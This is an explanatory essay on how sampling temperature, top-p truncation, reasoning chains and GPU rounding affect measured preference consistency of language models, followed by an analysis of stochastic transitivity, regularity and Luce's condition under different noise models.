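Buchanan and Foster measure how well a model satisfies six axioms, and temperature affects only three of the measures. The other three, for transitivity, monotonicity and continuity, depend only on which option the model is more likely to choose, and temperature doesn't change that. The transitivity measure uses the more likely option in each of three pairwise choices. The monotonicity measure checks whether the model is more likely to choose the portfolio with the higher expected return and lower risk, so a model that picks it 51% of the time passes as fully as one that picks it 99% of the time. For continuity, they gradually change one portfolio from worse than a reference portfolio to better, and check whether the probability of choosing it crosses 50%.

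The measures that change with temperature are completeness (here meaning only that the model answers with a label from the menu), reflexivity, and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Reflexivity requires a model to give the labels A and B equal probability when both stand for the same portfolio. Its index is 2/(1 + exp(d/T)), where d is the size of the logit gap between the two labels and T is the temperature. If the gap is 1, the index is 0.24 at temperature 0.5, 0.54 at temperature 1 and 0.76 at temperature 2. The index for independence of irrelevant alternatives uses the same formula, with d as the change in the gap between A and B when a clearly worse third option is added to the menu. An evaluator could therefore raise a model's score on both indices just by raising the temperature.

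Completeness usually falls as temperature rises. Suppose A leads B by 5 logits, and each of 100,000 other tokens is 20 logits below A. At temperature 1, the model answers A or B more than 99.9% of the time. At temperature 2, it does so only 19% of the time, because the tiny probabilities of the other tokens have grown and there are so many of them. A is still twelve times as likely as B. A model can therefore start to produce nonsense long before its choices between two options become even, which may be why Cullen and colleagues found no temperature at which an untrained model was as random as their trained ones.

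### Separating the scale of preferences from the temperature

Someone who sees only a model's sampled choices cannot tell strong preferences at a high temperature from weak preferences at a low one. Buchanan and Foster give each portfolio a utility of V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return in per cent, R is the variance plus μ², and β measures aversion to risk. They assume that a portfolio's logit is κV plus a constant that is the same for every option in the prompt. The *scale* κ converts utility into logits. The constant cancels when we compare two options, so the logarithm of the odds of A over B is

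(κ/T) × (V_A − V_B).

The scale and the temperature affect choice probabilities only through their ratio. In the earlier example, one portfolio has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. If β is 0.01, their utilities are 3.75 and 6.56. A model with a scale of 0.4 at temperature 1 picks the second portfolio about 75% of the time, and so does a model with a scale of 0.8 at temperature 2. The two models would also have the same choice probabilities for every other pair of portfolios, so we couldn't tell them apart by drawing more samples.

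Risk aversion, β, does not have this problem. Portfolios differ in both return and risk, so an analyst can estimate how strongly each affects the log-odds. The coefficient on return is κ/T and the coefficient on risk, R, is −βκ/T. Dividing the second by the first and changing the sign gives β, because κ/T cancels. The analyst can therefore infer from the choices how the model trades return against risk, but not how large its logit gaps are.

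Buchanan and Foster can also recover the scale because they set the temperature to 1 themselves, but a customer of a service that hides the temperature cannot. If the model picks the second portfolio 75% of the time one month and 90% the next, the company may have retrained it or only lowered the temperature. Under this choice model, varying a known temperature adds no information about preferences, since it multiplies all the log-odds by the same factor.

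Two models running at the same temperature can differ in how noisy their choices are. Buchanan and Foster's estimates of the scale that converts utility into logits differ almost forty-fold across models. If a bias towards one label were worth the same utility in two models, it would produce a much larger logit gap, and a much worse reflexivity score, in the model with the larger scale.

### Options with more than one token

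Temperature preserves the order of tokens by probability, but it can change the order of options when several tokens count as the same option. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives probability 0.4 to the only token for answer A, and 0.3 to each of two tokens for answer B, one with a leading space and one without. The model then answers B 60% of the time, but at temperature 0 it always answers A, because A's token is the most likely.

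Lowering the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. At temperature 0.5, A's weight is 0.4² = 0.16 and B's is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, so B still leads narrowly. A overtakes B when the temperature falls below about 0.41, and at 0.2 A gets 68%.

In the noisy comparison, B has two tokens, so it receives two shocks, and only the higher one matters. This advantage shrinks as the shocks get smaller. When a label has several tokens, Buchanan and Foster add up their probabilities and give the logit that a single token would need to have the same total. That logit is T × ln Σ exp(u/T), where the sum is over the label's tokens. For two tokens with equal logits, it equals their common logit plus T × ln 2. B's score therefore depends on the temperature, and no fixed pair of scores for A and B describes the model at every temperature.

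An evaluator can avoid this reversal by using labels that each have only one token, or by masking the alternative spellings. It is harder to avoid in free-text answers, which a model can phrase in thousands of ways. A higher temperature makes an option with many natural phrasings more likely to be chosen, as it does with B.

### Answers that follow reasoning

Most current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and the sampler also chooses the tokens of that reasoning. Suppose a model starts its reasoning with either r1, which has probability 0.6, or r2, which has probability 0.4. After r1 it answers "yes" with probability 0.55, and after r2 with probability 0.05. Otherwise it answers "no". The four possible paths have these probabilities at temperature 1:

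| Reasoning | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| r2 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.65 |

At temperature 1, the model outputs "no" 65% of the time. Under greedy decoding, it takes r1, the more likely first step, and then outputs "yes", the more likely answer after r1. The most likely complete path is r2 followed by "no", with a probability of 0.38, since "no" is almost certain after r2. Greedy decoding misses this path because it chooses the most likely option at each step without considering later steps.

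The temperature setting of a language model normally applies to each token in turn. One could instead temper whole sequences, by raising the probability of each complete path to the power 1/T and rescaling so that all the paths add up to 1. The two methods agree at temperature 1 and come apart at lower temperatures:

| Temperature | "Yes" if each token is tempered | "Yes" if whole paths are tempered |
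|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The difference comes from the rescaling. At temperature 0.5, the squared probabilities of the two answers add to 0.505 after r1 (0.55² + 0.45²) and to 0.905 after r2 (0.05² + 0.95²). Token-by-token tempering rescales both sums to 1, which removes the effect of the answer being much more certain after r2. Tempering whole paths keeps that effect and so gives r2 more weight. But it requires the probabilities of all possible sequences, and real answers have far too many to list. It also doesn't guarantee that the most probable answer stays the most probable. If "no" had a single path with probability 0.4 and "yes" had two with 0.3 each, lowering the temperature of whole paths far enough would reverse the majority, just as it does for labels with several tokens.

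The same difficulty can arise when a model answers without reasoning first, if the experimenter pools its answers to several wordings of a question. Suppose A leads B by 5 logits in one wording and trails by 1 in two others. Averaged over the three, A wins 51% of the time at temperature 1, 41% at temperature 0.5 and 33% close to temperature 0. The more likely option in each wording stays the same, but as the temperature falls, the large lead counts for less relative to the two small ones, so the pooled preference switches from A to B.

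Buchanan and Foster's result avoids these complications because they tested models that do not reason first and required one-token answers. They compare such answers to fast, intuitive human judgment. Their findings may not carry over to longer answers. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the values implied by five models' short decisions on everyday dilemmas with those implied by longer answers. For the longer answers, they inferred a model's priorities from the order of its arguments. The two sets of values correlated only weakly. However, the longer answers also had to contain a fixed number of arguments, so the comparison changed the task as well as the length and does not isolate the effect of sampling.

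### Truncation

Many systems also restrict which tokens the sampler can draw. *Top-p sampling* keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With logits 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1 and a threshold of 0.9, A and B together have a probability of 0.91, so the sampler drops C, and the probabilities of A and B become 0.73 and 0.27. At temperature 2, the same threshold keeps all three.

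Truncation never reverses the order of the tokens it keeps, but it can change choices in ways that the noisy comparison cannot. Suppose a menu contains only A and B, with logits 2 and 1, and the threshold p is 0.7. A has a probability of 0.73, so the sampler keeps only A and never picks B. Now add C with a logit of 0, leaving the other two logits unchanged. A's probability falls to 0.67, which is below the threshold, so the sampler also keeps B. Adding C therefore raises B's choice probability from zero to 27%, even though C itself is never chosen. In a random utility model, adding an option can never raise the choice probability of an existing one. Buchanan and Foster therefore set p to 1, which switches truncation off.

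Truncation can also make Ok and Tserenjigmid's tests for indifference and indecisiveness give misleading results, because the threshold alone may keep a language model from ever picking an option. When a model reasons before answering, truncation can remove a whole line of reasoning along with its likely answer. In the example with r1 and r2, a threshold of 0.5 at temperature 1 gives the same result as greedy decoding, so the model always says "yes".

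### Variation at temperature 0

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet the same prompt can produce different answers. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Graphics processors split a model's sums into parts, and the split can depend on what other requests they are handling. The resulting tiny differences in the logits change the chosen token only if two tokens are almost tied for the highest logit. But after one token changes, the model computes every later token from a different text, so the rest of the answer can change too.

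Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) show how large the effect can be in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. They asked Llama-3.3-70B which of 300 airports a traveller from Indianapolis would choose as destinations, and to give each a probability. At temperature 0.2, a single run named 19 airports, and twenty runs together named 32 different ones. Twenty runs at temperature 0 still named 27. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B named 100 at both temperatures. Huang and colleagues attribute the variation at temperature 0 to rounding on graphics processors. This is plausible for long lists, which contain many near-ties, but the counts alone do not rule out other causes, such as how the hosting service handles a setting of zero.

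Temperature 0 is a poor way to find a model's "true" answer. It hides how strong the model's preferences are, can select an answer the model would give less than half the time at temperature 1, and can still produce different answers between runs. For one-token answers, it is better to read the logits. When the model reasons before answering, the total probability of each answer can usually be estimated only by sampling many complete responses and counting how often each answer appears.

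### What temperature sweeps have found

Only experiments can show how often temperature changes the order of a model's choices in practice. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked Llama-3.3-70B to compare 15 countries in pairs on six traits, such as which had the better "vibes" and which had the higher life expectancy. The model made its choices in five contexts: answering a neutral question, or writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. It could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before each choice, so a reversal like the one in the example with r1 and r2 was possible. The researchers repeated each comparison 20 times, balancing the order of the countries, and ranked the countries by wins minus losses.

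They then compared the rankings at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with those at temperature 1. From 0.2 upwards, the average rank correlation was at least 0.992 (1 means an identical order), and countries moved by about a fifth of a place on average. At temperature 0, the correlation was 0.976 and the average move was 0.54 places. They also tested whether the pairwise choices differed from those at temperature 1. Of 150 comparisons, 8 were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. When they changed the context and kept the temperature at 1, 22 of 60 results were significant.

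For this model and task, temperature hardly affected the overall ranking, but the context did affect it. This is weaker evidence about individual choices, because a country's rank depends on its results against 14 others, and a few close pairs could reverse without moving it far. The significance test also excluded choices that changed with the order of the options, about a fifth of the total in the main experiment. These probably include many of the close calls in which temperature matters most. The larger shift at temperature 0 is hard to interpret because Trhlik and colleagues treated that setting as deterministic and ran each comparison only once. The shift could come from greedy decoding, the smaller amount of data or both.

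Rank correlations also cannot show whether choice probabilities flattened. The differences between contexts were significant in 25 to 31 of 60 comparisons at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8, and in 22 at temperature 1, which is an indirect sign of flattening. Lower temperatures may have made the model's choices more consistent, so that real differences between contexts were easier to detect.

Huang and colleagues varied the temperature in the airport task from 0.1 to 1.0 in ten steps. They combined three departure airports with two traveller profiles and ran each combination ten times per temperature, for a total of 600 runs. They measured stability as the overlap between two runs' lists of the five most probable airports, which is the number of airports on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.93 at temperature 0.2 and 0.81 at temperature 1, with a low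 of 0.77 at temperature 0.8. The top five airports' share of the probability fell from 57% at temperature 0.1 to 49% at temperature 1.

The model writes these probabilities as numbers in its answer. Temperature affects how the sampler picks the digits, but it doesn't directly rescale the stated probabilities, which is why the effect is so mild. If 0.15 for Chicago and 0.12 for Los Angeles were token probabilities at temperature 1, Chicago would lead by more than nine to one at temperature 0.1, but a model that writes "0.15" at both temperatures has reported the same preference. Stated probabilities are therefore less sensitive to the sampler than choices are, but they measure something different, and a model that gives Chicago a 15% chance may not pick it 15% of the time.

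### Whether the sampler is part of the agent

On one view, the agent is the set of weights, and the sampler is external noise, like a shaky hand that sometimes presses the wrong button. Buchanan and Foster take this view, treating the logits as the systematic part of choice and temperature as decoding noise. The weights compute the logits before temperature has any effect, and anyone can change the temperature without changing the weights. It would be odd if changing a setting gave the model new preferences. Huang and colleagues reasoned similarly when they repeated their experiments at temperature 0 to confirm that the results were intrinsic to the models.

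The view works well for a one-token answer with a single token per option, where the weights supply one logit gap and temperature only rescales it. It works less well when the model reasons first. In the example, the weights make "yes" more likely after r1 and "no" more likely after r2, and the sampler determines which of r1 and r2 precedes the answer. Greedy decoding does not remove the sampler's influence, because always taking the top token is also a way of choosing between r1 and r2.

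Its defenders can reply that temperature 1 is special because the first stage of training adjusts the weights so that the probabilities at that temperature match the training text. A 65% probability of "no" at temperature 1 could then count as the model's preference. But later training often rewards the model for complete answers, sampled at whatever temperature the developers choose. If they sample at 0.7, it is not obvious why temperature 1 should still reveal what the model prefers.

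On the other view, the agent is the weights and the sampler together. Reinforcement learning calls this a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, so changing the temperature changes the policy. This view fits deliberate randomisation better. The penalty taker described earlier should shoot left a third of the time because saves on the left count double. If a language model has learned to do this at temperature 1, the odds of left against right are 1 to 2. At temperature 0.5 they are 1 to 4, so it shoots left only a fifth of the time, and a goalkeeper who notices can gain an advantage by diving right. At temperature 0 it always shoots right. Lowering the temperature therefore gives the model a worse strategy rather than removing noise from the one it had.

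A drawback of this view is that it multiplies agents. Two customers who run the same weights at temperatures of 0.5 and 1 would be dealing with different agents, even if both agents rank every option identically. The view also counts some changes as gains in coherence when they look more like artefacts. A model that switches between A and B at temperature 1 will, apart from rounding, never switch at temperature 0, even though its weights still put A and B exactly as close to a tie.

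Which view to use depends on what someone wants to know. A researcher comparing the rankings in two sets of weights should use logits where possible, since otherwise a difference in settings can be mistaken for a difference in preferences. A company deciding whether to let a model trade on its behalf needs to know how the whole system behaves, and should test it with the temperature, truncation and reasoning that the company will use in practice. If the most common answer at those settings differs from the most common answer at temperature 1, as in the "yes" and "no" example, the company has to plan for the answer at its own settings.

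## Which kinds of noise break transitivity and consistency across menus

Softmax sampling is only one way for choices to be noisy. An agent may also slip at random, find some comparisons harder than others, rank the options differently on different runs, or overlook an option. Each kind of noise can produce only some patterns of choice probabilities, so an observer can rule out a kind by finding a pattern it cannot produce. These patterns concern the agent's true choice probabilities, not estimates from a limited number of runs.

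### Conditions on pairwise choices

Suppose an agent picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. *Weak stochastic transitivity* then requires it to pick A over C at least 50% of the time. *Moderate stochastic transitivity* raises the minimum to the smaller of the two rates, 60%, and *strong stochastic transitivity* raises it to the larger, 70%. All three conditions apply only when the first two rates are both at least 50%. The strong condition implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one. The weak condition is ordinary transitivity applied to preferences inferred with the majority rule.

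*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that an analyst who assumes the strong condition can estimate the choice probabilities for a large set of options from noisy comparisons. It also proves that the moderate and weak conditions are too loose for meaningful estimates. Under the weak condition, even an analyst who knows the whole ranking can infer only that the better option in each pair is chosen at least half the time.

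The *triangle inequality* does not mention one half. It requires that P(A,C) is at most P(A,B) + P(B,C), however we label the options, much as a direct route is never longer than a detour. An equivalent form adds up the rates around a cycle:

P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2.

If an agent picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the triangle inequality requires it to pick A over C at least 30% of the time. An agent that does so 40% of the time satisfies the triangle inequality but violates weak stochastic transitivity, which requires at least 50%. If the first two rates are both 90%, the triangle inequality requires at least 80%, so an agent that picks A over C 60% of the time violates the triangle inequality but satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. Moderate stochastic transitivity implies both conditions.

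### Conditions across menus

*Regularity* requires that adding an option to a menu never makes the agent more likely to pick one of the original options. If the agent picks A over B 70% of the time, then once C is available, it may pick A at most 70% of the time and B at most 30%. Shares of 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C are allowed, but 75%, 15% and 10% are not, because A's share has risen.

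Regularity also restricts pairwise choices. Let P(A,C) be the rate at which A is chosen over C when only those two are offered. With three options, A's share of the full menu cannot exceed P(A,C), B's cannot exceed P(B,A), and C's cannot exceed P(C,B). The three shares add up to 1, so these three rates add up to at least 1. The opposite rates, P(C,A), P(A,B) and P(B,C), therefore add up to at most 2, which is the triangle inequality.

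*Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, requires the odds of picking one option over another to stay the same when other options are added. If the agent picks A over B with odds of 7 to 3, and C is added and takes 10% of the choices, A must get 63% and B 27%. In *Law of Demand and Stochastic Choice*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2018) write the condition as a product. The probability of picking A from the larger menu (0.63) equals the probability of picking either A or B from it (0.9) times the probability of picking A when only A and B are on offer (0.7). They prove that the condition holds exactly when the agent first narrows every menu to the best options according to a single ranking that allows ties, and then picks among those in proportion to fixed weights. Luce's condition therefore implies all the others. An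 agent that always picks its favourite also satisfies it, because this is the case where the ranking has no ties.

### A constant tremble

Suppose an agent ranks A above B above C. It picks the best available option 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the whole menu, including the best option. It therefore picks the better option from any pair 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 90% of the time. Because all three pairwise rates are equal, they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but only with equality. Some authors also require A to beat C strictly more often than A beats B and than B beats C, if both of those rates exceed one half. *Is Complexity the Problem?* includes this requirement. A tremble fails it because the agent is as likely to choose wrongly between the best and worst options as between neighbours.

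From the full menu, the agent picks A about 86.7% of the time and B and C 6.7% each. Adding an option never makes another more likely to be chosen, so regularity holds. Luce's condition fails badly, because the agent picks B over C nine times out of ten when they are the only options but picks them equally often when A is available. With A on the menu, it picks B or C only by mistake, and its mistakes don't depend on how it ranks them. The epsilon-greedy learner shows the same pattern, but its random choices are deliberate.

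### Independent noise of equal size

Softmax sampling belongs to the family of independent-noise models, which add a fresh shock to each option's fixed score. The oldest is L. L. Thurstone's model from 1927, whose most common version uses normally distributed shocks with equal variance. The Bradley–Terry model for pairs gives each option a positive weight w, and the probability of choosing A over B is P(A,B) = w_A/(w_A + w_B). Luce's rule extends this to larger menus. If we write each weight as exp(u/T), Luce's rule is the softmax, and the shocks have a Gumbel distribution.

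All of these models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. A beats B unless the difference between their shocks outweighs A's lead in score. Every shock comes from the same distribution, so the probability of winning depends only on the lead and never falls as the lead grows. If A leads B and B leads C, A's lead over C is the sum of those two leads, so A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and Gumbel shocks at temperature 1, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time.

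The same pattern can arise without any shocks. *Is Complexity the Problem?* describes an agent that chooses the probability of picking A by weighing the expected payoff against a penalty for choosing precisely. A larger difference in payoffs gives the agent more reason to choose precisely, so the choices again satisfy the strong condition.

Gumbel shocks also satisfy Luce's condition, because the odds of A over B are exp((u_A − u_B)/T) whatever else is on the menu. Other shocks generally do not. Suppose each shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, A's score is 0.5, and the scores of B and C are 0. A beats B with probability 0.875, or odds of 7 to 1. When C is added to the menu, the agent picks A with probability 0.792 and B with probability 0.104, so the odds of A over B rise to 7.6 to 1.

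These results assume that an option keeps its score from one menu to the next, which nothing guarantees in a language model.

### Noise of unequal size

Someone may know two restaurants well and a third only from mixed reviews. Suppose the restaurants' scores are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and the shocks are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for A and B but 5 for the unfamiliar C. The person picks A over B 76% of the time, B over C 58% and A over C 65%. Strong stochastic transitivity fails because it would require at least 76% for the last pair. The person still has one ranking, which agrees with the more common choice in every pair. An agent can therefore violate the strong condition and have a single ranking.

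Moderate stochastic transitivity still holds. With normal shocks, the probability that A beats B depends on the gap between their scores divided by the standard deviation of the difference between their shocks. Call this standard deviation s(A,B). It behaves like a distance, in that s(A,C) never exceeds s(A,B) + s(B,C). In the restaurant example, A's ratio against C is therefore at least

(1 + 1)/(s(A,B) + s(B,C)),

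which lies between 1/s(A,B) and 1/s(B,C), so A must beat C at least as often as the less certain of the other two pairs.

More generally, the difficulty of a comparison may depend on which two options are being compared. Two laptops that differ only in colour are easy to compare, while two with different operating systems, speeds and storage are hard to compare even if one is clearly worth more. *Is Complexity the Problem?* distinguishes two models. In the *moderate utility model*, difficulty behaves like a distance, and the argument above still applies. In the *weak utility model*, a pair can have any level of difficulty. A can then beat B 90% of the time and B beat C 90% of the time while A beats C only 60% of the time, because A and C are unusually hard to compare. This violates the strong and moderate conditions and the triangle inequality. The weak condition still holds, because difficulty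 moves a choice rate towards one half but never past it.

The strong condition can also fail when the agent makes no apparent mistake. The agent that cannot compare flats with houseboats chooses the cheaper flat over the more expensive one 100% of the time, and the more expensive flat over the houseboat 50% of the time. The strong condition would then require it to choose the cheaper flat over the houseboat every time, but it does so only half the time. Ok and Tserenjigmid make the same point with an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which a one-dollar discount on a trip to Paris does not settle the choice between Paris and Rome.

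A single ranking guarantees the weak condition only if the noise is suitably symmetric. Suppose three options get their totals from rolls of fair three-sided dice: A's die has faces 2, 4 and 9, B's has 1, 6 and 8, and C's has 3, 5 and 7. All three average 5, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Adding 0.2 to all of A's numbers and 0.1 to all of B's ranks the options A, B, C by average total without changing these probabilities. The cycle arises because the distributions have different shapes. It cannot occur if the noise has the same distribution for every option, however lopsided that distribution is.

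### A ranking drawn afresh each time

Now suppose that an agent has no fixed scores. Before each choice, it draws one of three rankings, each with probability one third, and follows it:

| Ranking drawn | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A two thirds of the time each, as in the group of three people with these rankings. Weak stochastic transitivity requires the agent to pick A over C at least half the time, but the agent does so only one third of the time. The moderate and strong conditions therefore fail too.

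The triangle inequality holds because no ranking can place A above B, B above C and C above A. Each draw satisfies at most two of these three comparisons, so the three rates cannot add up to more than 2. In this example, every ranking satisfies exactly two, so the sum is 2 and the cycle is as strong as an evenly balanced one can be. If an agent picked A over B, B over C and C over A 70% of the time each, the sum would be 2.1, and no mixture of rankings could produce it. The same is true of the cycle that Ok and Tserenjigmid use as an example, with rates of four fifths, two thirds and two thirds, which add up to about 2.13.

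Regularity holds for a similar reason. If the agent draws a ranking that makes it pick A from a large menu, the same ranking would make it pick A after some of the other options were removed. In the three-ranking example, A's share is two thirds against B alone and one third against either C alone or B and C together. Luce's condition fails because adding C lowers the odds of A over B from 2:1 to 1:1.

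If an observer sees only pairwise choices among at most five options, a mixture of rankings can reproduce those choices whenever every triple satisfies the triangle inequality. Ok and Tserenjigmid cite Peter Fishburn for this theorem. With more than five options, the inequality is still necessary but no longer sufficient. If there are three options and the observer also sees choices from the full menu, a mixture of rankings can reproduce the choices if and only if they satisfy regularity. *Irrational Random Utility Models* uses this result, which dates from 1960.

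These cases also occur in real data. In Tversky's 1969 experiment and a 2011 replication, a total of 26 people chose 20 times between each pair of five gambles. Ok and Tserenjigmid treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and find that 16 people satisfied the triangle inequality throughout. Four of those 16 violated weak stochastic transitivity, so a mixture of rankings could describe their choices even though their majority choices did not form a ranking. With 20 choices per pair, some of the violations may be due to chance. There is also disagreement about whether an agent that keeps drawing new rankings is rational.

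Pairwise rates often leave the type of noise open. *Is Complexity the Problem?* reports an experiment in which the participants as a group chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58%, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%. The strong condition fails, but the moderate one holds. One ranking with unequal noise could explain this if KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare. So could four groups of people, each with a fixed ranking and no noise:

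| Ranking | Share |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Some choice rates fit only one of the two explanations. If someone chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, one ranking with a difficult pair can explain the rates, but a mixture of rankings cannot. The cycle, in which each option is chosen over the next two thirds of the time, fits a mixture, but no single ranking matches the majority choice in every pair.

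### The red bus and the blue bus

The standard objection to Luce's condition concerns a commuter who drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The commuter does not care about colour, so we would expect them to keep driving half the time and to take each bus a quarter of the time. But Luce's condition requires the odds of car over red bus to stay even when the blue bus is added. If the two buses are equally popular, each of the three options must then get one third, so the commuter would have to drive less often than before.

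The sensible commuter violates Luce's condition, since the odds of car over red bus rise from even to 2 to 1. They satisfy regularity, because the car's share stays the same and the red bus's share falls. A mixture of rankings describes their choices exactly. On half the days, perhaps the dry ones, they rank both buses above the car, and on the other half they rank the car above both buses. A coin toss decides which bus ranks higher. Whatever makes one bus attractive on a given day also makes the other attractive, and models with independent shocks omit this correlation.

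A language model could satisfy Luce's condition by mistakenly treating duplicates as separate options. If the labels for the car and the red bus have equal logits, and adding the blue bus introduces a label with the same logit and changes nothing else, the softmax gives each label a probability of one third. A model that recognised the buses as duplicates would have to lower both of their logits relative to the car's, which would violate the condition. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem in their test of the condition by adding a clearly worse portfolio rather than a near-copy of an existing one.

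### Limited attention

An agent with a stable ranking may fail to notice some of the options. Suppose it ranks A above B above C, but notices A 10% of the time, B 50% and C 90%, each independently. It picks the best option it notices. If it notices none, it checks the whole menu and picks the best option there.

The agent chooses B over A only when it overlooks A and notices B, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it picks A over B 55% of the time. By the same calculation, it picks B over C 55% of the time, but A over C only 19% of the time. Its choice probabilities form a cycle although its ranking never changes. So a violation of weak stochastic transitivity does not prove that an agent lacks a stable ranking either, only that it has no ranking that it follows at least half the time in every pair.

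As long as the chance of noticing each option does not depend on the menu, this agent chooses as if it drew a ranking that places the options it notices above those it overlooks. It therefore satisfies regularity and the triangle inequality. The three rates around the cycle are 55%, 55% and 81%, which add up to 1.91.

If attention depends on the menu, choices need not be transitive or consistent across menus. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe an agent that notices only y when choosing between x and y or between y and z, but overlooks y when all three are available. It therefore always picks y from those two pairs and never from the full menu. Adding z to the menu of x and y raises the share of x from zero to a positive number, which violates regularity.

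### Decoys and what regularity adds

Suppose an agent picks a cheap laptop over a fast one 60% of the time. A shop then adds a third laptop that is slower and more expensive than the fast one. The agent almost never picks it, but the fast laptop looks like a bargain next to it, and the agent now picks the fast one 55% of the time, up from 40%. Psychologists call this a *decoy effect*, in which an added option draws choices towards an original option that is better in every respect.

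The fast laptop's share has risen from 40% to 55%, so regularity fails. Adding the blue bus violated only Luce's condition, which we could explain by supposing that two options appeal to the agent on the same days. We can't explain the decoy's effect this way, because the fast laptop cannot come first among three options more often than it comes first among two of them, whatever rankings the agent draws and however strongly its shocks are correlated. The menu must have changed how the agent evaluates the laptops or which ones it considers.

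If nobody ever picks the added option, Luce's condition and regularity coincide. The shares of the two original options add up to 1, so any change in their odds raises one of the shares. Buchanan and Foster's test comes close to this case because the third portfolio is clearly worse. If a model almost never picks it, a large change in the odds between the original portfolios is evidence of a decoy effect, not just of correlated noise.

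A failure of regularity can still have a good explanation. In an example by Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner picks chicken when the only alternative is steak, but switches to steak when the menu also includes frogs' legs, which he dislikes. He may infer from the frogs' legs that the restaurant has a skilled cook who can be trusted with a steak.

Eliminating inferior options before choosing can have the same effect. Suppose an agent first discards any flat that is worse in every respect than another on the list, then picks among the rest with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. If two mediocre flats have a weight of 2 each and a houseboat has a weight of 3, the agent picks the houseboat 3/7 of the time, or 43%. If the list also includes a flat with a weight of 3 that is better than both mediocre ones in every respect, the agent discards those two and the houseboat's share rises to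 50%. No mixture of rankings can produce this increase, yet this kind of procedure ranks among the most rational by Ok and Tserenjigmid's measure.

Noise can also hide a menu effect. *Irrational Random Utility Models* considers a group in which some people draw rankings of chicken, steak and frogs' legs with equal probability, while the others switch from chicken to steak when frogs' legs are added to the menu. Regularity fails only if the switchers make up more than one seventh of the group. Likewise, an agent that switches on one run in seven and draws a ranking as above on the others picks steak 3/7 of the time from both menus, because switching adds as many steak choices as frogs' legs take away.

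Two opposite menu effects can cancel out exactly in the choice probabilities. Suppose that when frogs' legs are added to the menu, the agent switches from chicken to steak on half the runs and from steak to chicken on the other half. It then picks each dish half the time from both menus, just like an agent that tosses a coin between two ordinary rankings, even though it doesn't follow any ranking across both menus on any run.

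### The noise types compared

The table shows which conditions always hold under each kind of noise. "Can fail" means that some agents with that kind of noise, but not necessarily all, violate the condition.

| Noise | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Triangle inequality | Regularity | Luce's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant tremble | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
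| Independent Gumbel noise of equal size (Luce, Bradley–Terry, softmax with fixed scores) | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Independent normal noise of equal size (Thurstone) | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| Independent normal noise, size differs by option | Can fail | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| Difficulty differs by pair and behaves like a distance | Can fail | Holds | Holds | Holds | Pairs only | Pairs only |
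| Difficulty differs by pair without restriction | Can fail | Can fail | Holds | Can fail | Pairs only | Pairs only |
| New ranking drawn each time | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| Limited attention, independent of the menu | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| Attention or evaluation that depends on the menu | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

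"Pairs only" marks models that make no prediction about larger menus.

### Two meanings of "random utility"

Some papers on language models use "random utility" to mean only the independent-noise model. Buchanan and Foster write that the random utility model implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is true of the Gumbel version that matches the softmax. Economists usually apply the term to any agent or population whose choices come from drawing a whole ranking at random. This includes the sensible bus commuter and the three-ranking cycle, which both violate Luce's condition.

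Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) use the broad meaning in *Do large language models rank moral values?* and call it the "general random utility model". They contrast it with models in which one fixed ranking must account for at least half, or at least nine tenths, of a language model's choices in every pair.

A report that a language model "violates random utility" can therefore mean two different things. In the narrow sense, the model may only have recognised that two options are near-copies. In the broad sense, no mixture of rankings can reproduce its choices, though it may still have a single underlying ranking. For example, the agent with rates of 90%, 90% and 60% violates random utility in the broad sense, but its choices agree with the ranking A, B, C at least 60% of the time in every pair.

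## Noise and deliberate mixing in choices between gambles

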